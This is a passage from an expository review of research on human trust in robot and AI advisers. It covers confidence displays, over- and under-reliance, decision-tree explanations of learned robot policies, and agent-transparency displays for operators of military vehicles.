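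The same confidence figure has different implications when the verdict is "dangerous". In one of Wang and colleagues' sample messages, the robot calls a café dangerous with 78% confidence, so entering without gear would lose about 140 seconds on average. Gear is still worth wearing at 55% confidence, because the expected loss without it is 99 seconds. For the cadets, the researchers' earlier rule of ignoring the robot below 75% confidence would have been nearly right for "safe" verdicts but wrong for "dangerous" ones.

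A cadet who heard only the robot's verdict had no good general rule to follow. Wearing the gear in all 15 buildings would take 600 seconds, the whole time limit. Always obeying the robot could use up almost as much time. The researchers mention false negatives from its vision system, so it probably erred by calling dangerous buildings safe. Three such mistakes would cause three injuries and add nine minutes of penalties.

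The threshold of 0.22 is only a guide. Cadets who minded being injured, even in a simulation, had reason to wear the gear at a lower risk, and those about to run out of time might reasonably have gone without it at a higher one.

### How much wrong advice the cadets followed

The formula used above for the online experiment, (f − c + w) / 2, also gives the share of all decisions in which the cadets followed wrong advice. With 20% of the advice wrong (w = 0.2), this comes to

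- (0.893 − 0.69 + 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.20 without the confidence figure, and
- (0.789 − 0.851 + 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.07 with it.

Since wrong advice made up 0.20 of the total, the cadets followed practically all of it when they had only the verdict.

| Message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | Nearly all |
| Verdict and confidence | 90% | 35% |

Without the confidence figure, cadets rejected about one recommendation in ten, and nearly all the rejected recommendations were correct. Rejecting the same number at random would have raised their share of correct decisions from 69% to about 74%. An injury may have made them suspicious of the robot's next verdicts, which were usually right, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

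These estimates assume that a "correct" decision means using gear in a dangerous building and going without it in a safe one. Wang and colleagues explain the term only as "ending in safety". Taken literally, that would also count needless gear as correct, because the gear always neutralises the threat, as Gurney and colleagues note.

The literal reading makes no difference for cadets who saw only the robot's verdict. They made 31% of their decisions incorrectly. Following every piece of wrong advice would account for 20 percentage points of that. They rejected advice in 10.7% of cases, so rejections can account for the rest only if almost all of them were mistakes.

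On the literal reading, some rejections by cadets who saw the confidence figure may have been cases where they used gear they didn't need, which counted as correct. These cadets could then have followed anywhere from 35% to 75% of the wrong advice and from 80% to 90% of the right advice. On either reading, the confidence figure reduced over-reliance, but it may not have reduced under-reliance.

### Why a useful number can leave the fault hidden

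The researchers tested the cadets' understanding by asking which of the robot's components needed repair. The correct answer was the units that processed sound and video. Cadets answered correctly after about 41% of missions without the confidence figure and about 28% of missions with it, but their self-rated understanding rose by almost a full point when they saw the figure.

The contradiction is slightly weaker than it looks. A rating of 3.65 is below the middle of the scale, so the cadets did not claim to understand the robot well. The rating also comes from statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process", while the test covers only broken parts. Somebody could know roughly how the robot reached its verdicts without knowing which part was faulty. But the confidence message also gave cadets little basis for the higher rating.

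Explanations can produce the same feeling in users of other AI systems. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

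A confidence figure can improve decisions without explaining anything because the choice about whether to wear the gear depends only on the probability of danger. Different problems can produce the same figure. The robot might report "safe, 67% confident" because its camera and microphone disagree, or because both gave weak readings. The gear is worth wearing in either case, but a mechanic would need to know which problem occurred, and that information is lost when the robot combines its readings into one number.

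This explains why the figure did not improve diagnosis, but not why it went with lower scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets who saw the figure followed it without thinking about where it came from, while those without it had to work out from experience what was wrong with the robot. They did not test this idea, and the difference may instead come from injuries. Cadets without the figure walked unprotected into more of the dangers that the robot had missed, and if they could see what had injured them, each injury was a vivid clue to the faulty part.

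Not knowing the fault did little harm within a mission, but it matters more when somebody has to repair the robot or when conditions change. If the gunmen in a town stayed silent, for example, the broken camera would miss them and the microphone would pick up nothing. The readings would agree, and the robot would be wrongly confident that the building was safe. An operator who knew that the camera misses gunmen might put on protective gear anyway, while one who had only learned to follow the confidence figure would go in without it.

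In the online experiments, people who saw readings from all three sensors made decisions about as well as those who saw the robot's confidence. The readings also showed which sensor disagreed with the others, so they might have helped with diagnosis, but the cadet study did not include them.

### Confidence signals on physical robots

The scout robot existed only on a screen. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) had already studied confidence signals on a physical robot. Participants sent it through a course of labelled boxes and could either let it steer itself or take over the steering. At certain points the robot became unreliable, so participants had to decide whether to leave it in control, which is close to deciding whether to follow its advice.

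*Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, gives more details. Participants' pay depended on speed, collisions, wrong turns and some secondary tasks, so they had a reason to choose well. Twelve people worked with a robot that gave no feedback, and 16 worked with one that displayed its confidence. Participants reported their trust during the run as well as after it. The reports during the run mattered because the questionnaires at the end missed the trust people had lost through early failures.

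People who saw the robot's confidence were better at dividing control between themselves and the robot, but their trust was no different. They also reported a higher workload and switched more often between steering and letting the robot steer. Yanco concludes that a robot should give such feedback only when it is failing. That would interrupt operators less, but a robot that estimates its own reliability poorly would then fail without warning them.

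Cadets who saw the robot's confidence trusted it far more. Participants who got feedback from the physical robot did not, yet both groups made better decisions. So a confidence signal apparently doesn't have to raise trust to improve reliance. However, the evidence from the physical robot is thin, because the groups were small and differed in age. Participants without feedback averaged 37 years old, and those with feedback averaged 22. The wider project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, also states that status feedback "can improve trust", though it may refer to a different experiment.

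In the companion paper *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) describe the ideal as trust that follows the robot's performance from moment to moment, and propose ways to measure how far people depart from this ideal.

A more recent experiment with a physical robot separated the confidence figures from the rest of the display. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, asked 25 people to move a robot arm with a joystick, first to put groceries on a shelf and then to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The arm guesses which object the person wants and helps to reach it. Its movement u is a mixture of the person's command uₕ and the robot's own command uᵣ:

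u = (1 − α)uₕ + αuᵣ

The weight α grows with the robot's confidence in its guess, so a confident wrong guess pulls the arm towards the wrong object. Without a display, the person has to infer the guess from how the arm moves.

One display drew a box around the object that the robot had guessed. Another drew boxes around all the candidate objects and gave a confidence figure for each. Two other versions gave similar information as speech through headphones. All four increased the share of time in which the robot's guess was right and reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four did not differ significantly, so adding confidence figures brought no measurable benefit over showing the guess alone.

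Only the plain box raised trust significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the sorting task. For the groceries, 52% of participants preferred the display with all the figures, but only 16% did for the cluttered table. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Hardly anyone chose the version that read the figures aloud.

The results probably differ from those of the scout task because of what the operator already knows. People who want the bottle can see at once that a box around the cup is a mistake, so they don't need to know how sure the robot is. Cadets couldn't check a "safe" verdict before entering the building, so a sign of doubt was much more useful to them. But with only 25 participants, Belsare and colleagues could easily have missed a small benefit from showing the robot's confidence.

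### When the displayed confidence is wrong

People can also make good use of accurate confidence displays outside robotics. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compares several aids for high-stakes decisions, reports that people who saw an AI system's confidence relied on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Written explanations had little effect on reliance.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) contains a simple recipe for an overconfident adviser, which makes it possible to calculate what such a display could do to a cadet. The researchers first draw the confidence c that the user will see. They then draw the real probability of being right from the range between 0.5 and c, with values near c the most likely. On average, the real probability is

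(0.5 + 2c) / 3.

An adviser that displays 80% is therefore right about 70% of the time. If the scout robot were equally overconfident, a "safe" verdict with 85% confidence would be right only 73% of the time. The chance of danger would then be 27%, so the gear would be worth wearing, but a cadet who trusted the displayed figure would go in without it. The cadet should go in unprotected only if the robot displays at least about 92% confidence, instead of the 78% that is enough when the display is accurate.

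Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to make such corrections. The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI system then gave an answer as to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and participants judged whether the answer was right. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

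People with an overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but 19% in the last ten, close to the 18% accepted by people with the standard display. People also learned to correct for an underconfident system. Adjusting was much harder when the scale was reversed, so that low confidence meant the system was probably right. In that group, 44% never learned to use the confidence figure properly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

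Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If c is the displayed confidence and v the probability that a participant gives to the system being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the participant's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly the participant responds to the displayed figure. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the participant's surprise at the result. In the group with the overconfident system, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With these averages, the equation implies that participants who saw "60% confident" treated the answer as about 70% likely to be right at the start and about 32% likely by the end. They had become more sceptical of the system overall and more sensitive to differences in its confidence.

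The experiment made this learning unusually easy. The system was wrong half the time, so people saw about 25 mistakes in a few minutes, while a cadet saw three per mission and then worked with a new robot. An ideal observer could also have used the system's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. Most people in the experiment with city photographs never noticed the overconfidence, and an operator who rarely finds out whether the advice was right would probably struggle too.

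A misleading display can also affect how people judge themselves. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers drifts towards the confidence an AI system displays. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure may come to feel 80% sure if the system displays 90%, which is further from the truth. The drift can also help, for example when people are even more overconfident than the system. When the AI worked as a peer, people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to reach less accurate joint decisions (correlation −0.425). This doesn't establish that the poor match caused the worse decisions, since people who know less about a task may do badly on both counts.

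## Learned robot policies shown to teammates as decision trees

Researchers wrote the scout robot's model of the world by hand, so it could always report a belief or a sensor's error rate. A robot that learns by trial and error may have neither to report, but its designers can still turn what it has learned into a decision tree, a short series of questions that leads to an action. People who see such trees can predict a machine's behaviour better, but they do not always work better with it, and many prefer a written explanation that helps them less.

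### Why a learned policy is hard to explain

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot can meet. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot finds its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. *Model-free* methods do this without a model of how the world works. A scout robot trained this way learns only which advice has tended to turn out well after which readings, and never estimates how often its camera misses a gunman.

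A simple version, here with invented numbers, stores a value Q for each combination of readings and advice. After each building, the robot moves the value a little towards the result r:

new Q = Q + a(r − Q)

The learning rate a sets the size of the step. Suppose that a is 0.1 and that the result is the time lost in seconds, written as a negative number. For a clear camera image and a quiet microphone, the robot has stored −40 for advising gear and −10 for advising none, so it advises none. If the operator then walks into a gunman and loses 180 seconds, the second value falls to

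−10 + 0.1 × (−180 + 10) = −27.

The robot has learned something, but its advice stays the same because −27 is still better than −40. A second injury lowers the value to −42.3, below −40, so the robot starts to advise gear.

An engineer can read these values but can't draw definite conclusions about gunmen from them. The figure −27 combines the chance of danger with the penalty for an injury, and it depends on which buildings the team visited recently, so nobody can translate it directly into "I am 85% confident". Larger systems replace the table of values with a neural network, which is even harder to interpret.

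The policy may also change during the mission, so an operator who has worked out when to ignore the robot may find a few buildings later that what they learned no longer applies. Wang and colleagues had noted in the cadet study that a robot's lack of transparency becomes worse when it can learn.

### Turning a policy into a tree

A *decision tree* asks about one feature of the situation at a time. Each answer leads to another question or to a "leaf", which names an action. A small tree for the scout robot might look like this:

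1. Did the chemical sensor detect anything? If yes, advise gear. If no, go to question 2.
2. Did the camera show a gunman? If yes, advise gear. If no, go to question 3.
3. Did the microphone pick up a hostile conversation? If yes, advise gear. If no, advise going in without it.

The robot can explain each recommendation by tracing its path through the tree. For example, it found no chemicals and no gunman but heard a hostile conversation, so it recommended wearing the gear. The tree also gives a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the advice, in this case a quiet microphone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in a study with 286 participants and found that counterfactual explanations did well and confidence scores did poorly.

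This kind of tree does not show how reliable the readings are. The operator can see that a "safe" verdict depends partly on the camera, but not that the camera misses gunmen.

Designers can make a decision tree the policy itself, so that the robot chooses its advice by going through the tree's questions. The explanations from such a *policy tree* are faithful because nothing else produces the advice. Designers can also train another kind of policy, such as a neural network, and then build a *fitted tree* that imitates it. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) say in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* that fitted trees have a critical flaw because they may only approximate what the machine does.

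Policy trees are awkward to train. Reinforcement learning often improves a policy through many small adjustments, and a yes-or-no question has no halfway answer to adjust. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, got round this with trees that give soft answers. For a reading x and a threshold t, a question sends a share p of the weight down the "yes" branch:

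p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

A larger k makes the answer closer to yes or no. The tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves, so training can adjust all the questions and leaves gradually. Designers then replace the soft answers with definite ones so that people can read the tree.

That last step can change the advice. Suppose the soft tree puts 60% of the weight on a leaf that scores gear at 0.55, and 40% on a leaf that scores it at 0.10. The average is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, which is below one half, so the soft tree advises against gear. The readable tree follows only the branch with 60% of the weight and advises gear. The readable tree is a faithful explanation only if the robot uses it in place of the soft one.

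In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) trained "expert" policies for robot navigation by reinforcement learning, then trained decision trees to imitate them. The trees could mimic the experts accurately, and the researchers also developed ways to modify the trees. If a robot runs the tree instead of the expert, any remaining difference between the two affects the robot's behaviour, but the tree still explains that behaviour accurately because it is the policy the robot follows.

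### A fitted tree that is right 95% of the time

Overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most. Imagine 1,000 buildings in which a learned policy gives this advice:

| Sensor readings | Buildings | Policy's advice | Fitted tree's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 900 | No gear | No gear |
| Chemicals detected | 50 | Gear | Gear |
| Clear image, hostile conversation | 50 | Gear | No gear |

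The fitted tree splits only on whether the sensor detected chemicals. It matches the policy in 95% of the 1,000 buildings, but in only half of those where the policy advises gear. Always advising against gear would match the policy in 90% of the buildings.

An operator who studied this tree would conclude that the robot ignores its microphone. If the operator then heard voices in a building the robot had called dangerous, they might wrongly attribute the warning to chemicals. The result would be worse if the robot used the tree as its policy. Suppose 40 of the 50 buildings in the bottom row contain gunmen. Under the cadets' time penalties, entering all 50 unprotected would lose 40 × 180 = 7,200 seconds, while wearing gear in all 50 would lose 2,000.

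Designers should therefore check agreement separately in the dangerous situations, and make mistakes there count for more when they fit the tree.

### A scout robot that learns during the mission

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) tested tree-based explanations on a version of the scout robot that used model-free reinforcement learning. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes the experiment. Each participant searched 45 buildings in a single mission with one of three robots. The first gave only its verdict. The second also explained the decision, for example by reporting that its sensors had detected traces of dangerous chemicals. The third explained both the decision and what it had learned from the result.

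The robot produced these messages from a tree that represented its current policy. The path through the tree gave the reason for the decision, and any change in the tree after the latest update showed what the robot had learned. After one mistake, the third robot told its operator that its estimate had been wrong and that it had updated its model, but that it would still give the same recommendation for the same readings. An update can change the model without changing the recommendation, as in the example above, where the stored value fell to −27 and the advice stayed the same. This was useful for the operator to know, because the robot could make the same mistake again.

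People who received both explanations followed significantly more of the robot's advice and made significantly more correct decisions than people in either of the other groups. The increase in compliance seemed to come from advice *not* to wear gear, which can be fatal to the operator if it is wrong.

Following the robot's advice more often was mostly sensible here. The robot made five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless, so an operator who always obeyed would have made 40 of 45 decisions correctly, or 89%. Participants averaged 29.4 correct decisions, or 65%. At most five of their 15.6 incorrect decisions can have come from following wrong advice, so they must have rejected at least 10.6 of the 40 correct recommendations, more than a quarter. Under-reliance was the larger problem, and the third robot's messages probably reduced it.

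But any message that made people more obedient would have improved their decisions in this mission. There were only two deadly mistakes, so the experiment could show little about whether explanations help people reject dangerous advice. No group had a robot that claimed to have learned without saying what it had learned, so the benefit may have come from reassurance rather than the content of the tree. A similar promise had made no significant difference to the cadets, but participants in the 45-building mission stayed with the same robot and could see whether it improved.

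People form ideas about learning machines even without an explanation. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *Can you see how I learn?* that people watching an agent learn drew conclusions about its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning. An explanation of learning may therefore have to correct mistaken ideas as well as add missing information.

### Early behaviour and trust questionnaires

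If researchers could tell in advance who will follow a robot too readily or too rarely, the robot could tailor its explanations to each person. Gurney and colleagues used data from 148 people in the 45-building experiment to compare two predictors of compliance. Participants completed the first, the cadets' questionnaire about trust in other people, before the mission. The second was their behavior in the first few buildings. The robot made the same mistakes in the same order for every participant, starting at building six.

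| Early measure | Difference in later compliance | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One point higher on the questionnaire | About 5 points lower | 10% |
| Followed the first recommendation | About 12 points higher | 13% |
| Followed the recommendation right after the first mistake | About 19 points higher | 22% |
| Followed all of the first seven recommendations instead of none | About 31 points higher | 22% |

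The last column includes the roughly 4% that the type of explanation accounts for by itself. All three behavioural measures were better predictors than the questionnaire. Contrary to what one would expect, people who said they trusted others more followed the robot less. In the earlier online experiment with the hand-built robot, following the first recommendation also predicted later compliance, while the questionnaire did not.

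The questionnaire's poor performance is understandable. Its designers made it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do, not what they did. Its statements are about people in general, such as "I usually trust people until they give me a reason not to trust them." Somebody can agree with that and still doubt a robot's camera. An early choice, by contrast, is nearly the same decision as the later ones.

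Even the best behavioural measures left more than three-quarters of the variation unexplained. They also predict compliance, not good judgement.

Questionnaires completed after a mission have a different weakness, because they partly measure the operator's own success. In the earlier online experiment, Gurney and colleagues found that people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent and higher in integrity, even after controlling for the version of the robot and how often people followed it. The researchers had scripted the sensor readings, so people with the same version received the same advice and differed only in what they did with it.

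### Watching a teammate and working with one

A tree might also help people coordinate with a machine that gives no advice. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The player had to build a house from 89 pieces with a computer-controlled teammate that could gather and craft materials but could not build.

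The teammate used one policy tree to guess what the player was doing and another to choose its own next action. The researchers designed both trees by hand as stand-ins for learned ones, with only four leaves each. The tree for choosing actions changed as the house progressed.

In a first study, 48 people watched recordings of the game that stopped every two minutes for questions with right answers. They saw no explanation, a short phrase stating the teammate's current decision, or the full trees with the active path highlighted. Compared with no explanation, both the phrase and the trees helped people understand how the teammate was deciding, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of its next action.

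In the second study, 30 people built the house, and the trees did not save time. Slower players finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with the trees or no explanation. Faster players took significantly longer when they had explanations, and they did better when the display showed only the teammate's own actions than when it also showed the teammate's guesses about the player's actions.

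The two studies' results are compatible if reading a tree takes attention, because people watching a recording have attention to spare, while a player has to stop building to look at the tree. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a reasonable idea of what a cooperative teammate would do, so they spent time reading the explanations and learned little from them.

The difference between novices and experts is tentative. The researchers noticed two clusters in the results and then divided the participants by how fast they had built the house alone, which gave 13 "novices" and 17 "experts". Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so the finding might not apply to complete beginners.

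Participants overall also rated the teammate with visible trees as more intelligent than the one without an explanation, and felt closer to it. As with the cadets who saw the robot's confidence, favourable impressions were a poor measure of the explanation's effect.

### Who finds a tree usable

Tambwekar and Gombolay varied the format of an explanation but kept its rules the same. They showed 231 online participants a simulated car's policy for driving on a three-lane motorway, as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program of if-else statements. Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next actions, first without the explanation and then with it.

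The researchers scored the improvement as

score = Σ(c × d) after the explanation − Σ(c × d) before it,

where d is +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Somebody who first got two right and two wrong, all with confidence 0.6, would start at zero. If they then got three right with confidence 0.8 and one wrong with confidence 0.4, their score would be 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. The measure rewards people for knowing when they are right, which is close to calibration.

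Tambwekar and Gombolay found that the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than the simplified text on this scale. People with the tree also got about one more of the four predictions right than people with either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree, and both texts easier to use than the program.

The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with less computer science experience, and some participants with little programming experience found the program confusing. One of them said it had made them "second guess" their first answer. Watching the car crash in an introductory video worsened people's attitude toward it but did not significantly affect their predictions.

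People may need an explanation less if they know the task well, as in Minecraft, and can get more out of a decision tree if they are used to formal rules. An experienced soldier with no background in computing might therefore have little use for a tree.

The value of better predictions also depends on the machine's role. A passenger who can predict that a car will fail to brake has time to take over. The operator of a recommender has already heard the advice, so does not need to predict it. The operator needs to know whether the rule behind the advice suits the present building, for example whether "no gunman on camera" is good evidence in thick smoke. The motorway study did not test that judgement, and its participants could study the explanation without having to carry out a mission at the same time.

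### Trees that teammates can edit

Someone who can read a policy may also be able to correct it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes tree-based teammates trained by reinforcement learning for Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game. People could edit their teammate's tree through a graphical interface between rounds. A scout operator who could do the same could add a question about the microphone after a mistake at one building, instead of waiting for the robot to make enough mistakes to learn a different policy.

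The researchers had another reason to let people edit the trees. They found that earlier learned teammates could not adapt to the strategies people preferred, and that high team scores came mostly from the machine working independently. A black-box teammate can therefore raise the score without being good to work with. But an operator who can edit the tree could overreact to one accident and remove a rule that was right in most other buildings.

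Policies that several robots learn together are harder to explain than a single robot's, because what one robot should do may depend on the others. Researchers have developed summaries of these joint policies, and in user studies the summaries helped people correctly answer questions about the robots. This is evidence that the summaries help people understand the robots, but not yet that they lead to better decisions in a working team. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes systematic tests of explanations in the standard human-agent teamwork benchmarks as still limited.

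### What an interpretable policy costs

The argument for using a policy tree from the start is that the tree shown to teammates is the policy the robot follows. Engineers can inspect every leaf before a mission, including those for rare and dangerous situations, and correct a bad one directly.

The main drawback of keeping a tree small is that it may give worse advice. The evidence that people can use trees comes from very small ones, with four leaves in the Minecraft trees and at most eight in the motorway policy. The maximum number of leaves doubles with each added level of questions, so a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024. An operator could still follow the path behind one recommendation in such a tree, but could hardly survey the whole policy. In some simulated control tasks, compact trees perform much worse than larger models, and trees big enough to compete are too big for people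 to check. In others, shallow trees match or even outperform the policies they imitate.

A policy tree would probably work well for the scout robot. Its three sensors give only a few possible readings each, so a modest tree could cover every combination. A tree is less suitable when the robot has to work from raw camera images, because no short list of questions about individual pixels will identify a gunman. Designers can let a neural network interpret the image and leave only the final decision to a tree. The operator could then learn that the robot advised against gear because it detected no gunman, but not why it failed to detect one.

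## Displays of an agent's reasoning for operators of several military vehicles

An operator of several vehicles has less attention for each one, and so less chance to learn when to doubt it, than an operator of a single robot. Researchers have therefore given such operators an *agent*, software that plans for the whole group and recommends what to do next. The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to make these agents easier to judge by displaying their goals, reasons and predictions. In one experiment, showing a short reason cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 54% to 19%, but adding one more detail raised it to 44%.

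### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information an agent can display into three levels. The levels are adapted from Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and goals, including the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

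Imagine that a truck has stopped outside the north gate of a base at night, and an agent recommends sending a ground robot to look at it. The three levels might add up to this display:

| Level | Information on the display |
|---|---|
| 1 | Send robot 2 to the north gate by the east road to identify the truck. Robot 2 is at the depot with 60% of its fuel. |
| 2 | Robot 1 is closer but has no night camera. The west road is shorter, but a patrol reported a roadblock there. |
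| 3 | Robot 2 should arrive in 9 minutes with 50% of its fuel. There is an 80% chance that the roadblock is still there. |

An operator who has just heard that engineers cleared the roadblock can see from level 2, but not from level 1 alone, that the agent chose the east road for an outdated reason. An operator who knows that the truck will leave in five minutes needs only the arrival time from level 3 to reject the plan.

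The uncertainty at level 3 also lets the operator work out how much new information it would take to change the plan. Suppose that the west road takes 6 minutes when it is clear, and that a roadblock adds 10. If p is the probability of a roadblock, the west road takes 6 + 10p minutes on average. With p at 0.8 this comes to 14 minutes, so the 9-minute east road is better. The west road becomes the better choice when

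6 + 10p < 9, that is, when p < 0.3.

In Endsley's theory, each level depends on the one before it. Chen and colleagues allow displays to skip levels, and suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. That would save time in the example, but without the agent's reasoning, the operator with news about the roadblock would not know that the news mattered.

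Displays can show much of this information graphically. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, the vehicles that would arrive soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the closest vehicle. Another design packed five kinds of evidence about trustworthiness into one icon. Chen and colleagues warn that people would need a long time to learn all the combinations, and that some combinations look almost the same.

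They expected these displays to increase workload, because operators would have more to read, although an agent can save them some effort by calculating the likely outcomes itself. They did not expect the displays to increase trust in general, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower trust.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the levels with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup, and the participant picked one. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the agent did not take account of outside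 information such as the commander's intent. A participant who always chose the preferred plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

Participants performed better as the display showed more of the agent's reasoning, and they took no longer to respond and reported no higher workload. Their trust also rose, although the agent was wrong equally often with every display. As with the scout robot that had a broken camera, participants may have been rating the agent's usefulness to them, which did increase.

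The task suited displayed reasons well because participants had information that the agent had not considered. They could compare its reasons with what they knew, like the operator who hears about the roadblock. Reasons would probably help less when the operator has no information beyond what the agent has already considered.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues that did find drawbacks. People identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the results improved their trust and performance, but they decided more slowly and reported a higher workload.

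### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Level 3 combines what the agent expects with how sure it is, so an experiment that adds the whole level cannot show which part helped. Later work added the two parts one at a time. In a study that *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes, participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They used four displays in turn:

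1. The robot's surroundings, resources and current goal.
2. The same, plus the main motive behind its actions, such as saving time.
3. The same, plus its predictions, such as how much of its resources it would use.
4. The same, plus how uncertain its information was.

People understood the robot's reasoning better with the third display than with the second. They also predicted its actions better and trusted it more than with either of the first two. This suggests that seeing the expected result of an action helped people understand the reason for it. Showing uncertainty in the fourth display brought no further benefit. Trust was slightly but not significantly lower, and workload was about the same with all four displays.

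These participants monitored the robot and did not have to accept or reject a plan. Information about uncertainty may be more useful to someone who has to choose. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. It found that when the interface showed uncertainty, operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the display, but seemed to find it less usable. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also report that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. Decisions can apparently improve without a rise in trust, as they did with the physical robot that displayed its confidence.

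The pattern was reversed in an air traffic control study that Chen and colleagues discussed when they introduced the model. Colours and symbols that showed uncertainty helped people judge the situation, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not make them significantly more accurate. So neither part of level 3, projection or uncertainty, is always the useful one.

### A convoy and a stale report

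Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied *complacency*, the tendency of busy people to leave a task to imperfect automation without checking it enough. In two experiments, participants guided a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle through a simulated city. An agent called RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route whenever the convoy approached a possible danger, and the participant accepted or rejected the change. Participants also had to spot threats on the vehicles' cameras and answer questions from their commander. Messages arrived about every 30 seconds.

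Each participant carried out three missions of about half an hour. In each mission, RoboLeader made six recommendations, two of them wrong. An icon on the map marked the possible danger, and messages from the commander either confirmed it or reported that the area was clear. Participants therefore had enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader.

The first experiment had 60 participants, 20 in each of three groups. One group received only the recommendation. The second also received a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third received the reason and the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report behind it. The percentages below are calculated from Wright and colleagues' averages.

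| Message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust (12 to 84) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 14.1 | 58.6 | 7.6 s |
| Reason | 91% | 19% | 15.7 | 54.4 | 7.5 s |
| Reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 14.7 | 61.6 | 8.1 s |

People who received a reason followed wrong advice significantly less often than either of the other groups. Their advantage across all decisions was less certain, partly because only a third of the recommendations were wrong. It narrowly missed significance against the group with no reason and was not significant against the group that saw the age of the report.

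The reason gave participants no new information, since the icon on the map already showed the danger. But a busy operator who reads "possible roadside bomb" next to the recommendation knows what to look for in the commander's messages, and can reject the change if the commander reports that the area is clear. Without a reason, it is easier to accept the recommendation and go back to the cameras.

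The age of the report could also have been useful, but its meaning was unclear. Fog reported six hours ago has probably lifted, while a bomb could still be there. Wright and colleagues told participants what the number stood for but not how to use it. They hoped the number would encourage participants to question the information, but concluded that its ambiguity led participants to defer to the agent instead.

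Twelve people in the experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them had seen the age of the reports, so not everyone who saw it was misled. Some participants apparently used the number well or ignored it, while others did much worse.

The group that followed wrong advice least often also trusted the agent least, although its trust differed significantly only from that of the group shown report ages. This fits Chen and colleagues' expectation that information about an unreliable agent can reduce trust. Mercado and colleagues' participants trusted their agent more as they saw more of its reasoning, so a change in trust is not a good sign of whether a display is working.

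### The same agent with a fuller map

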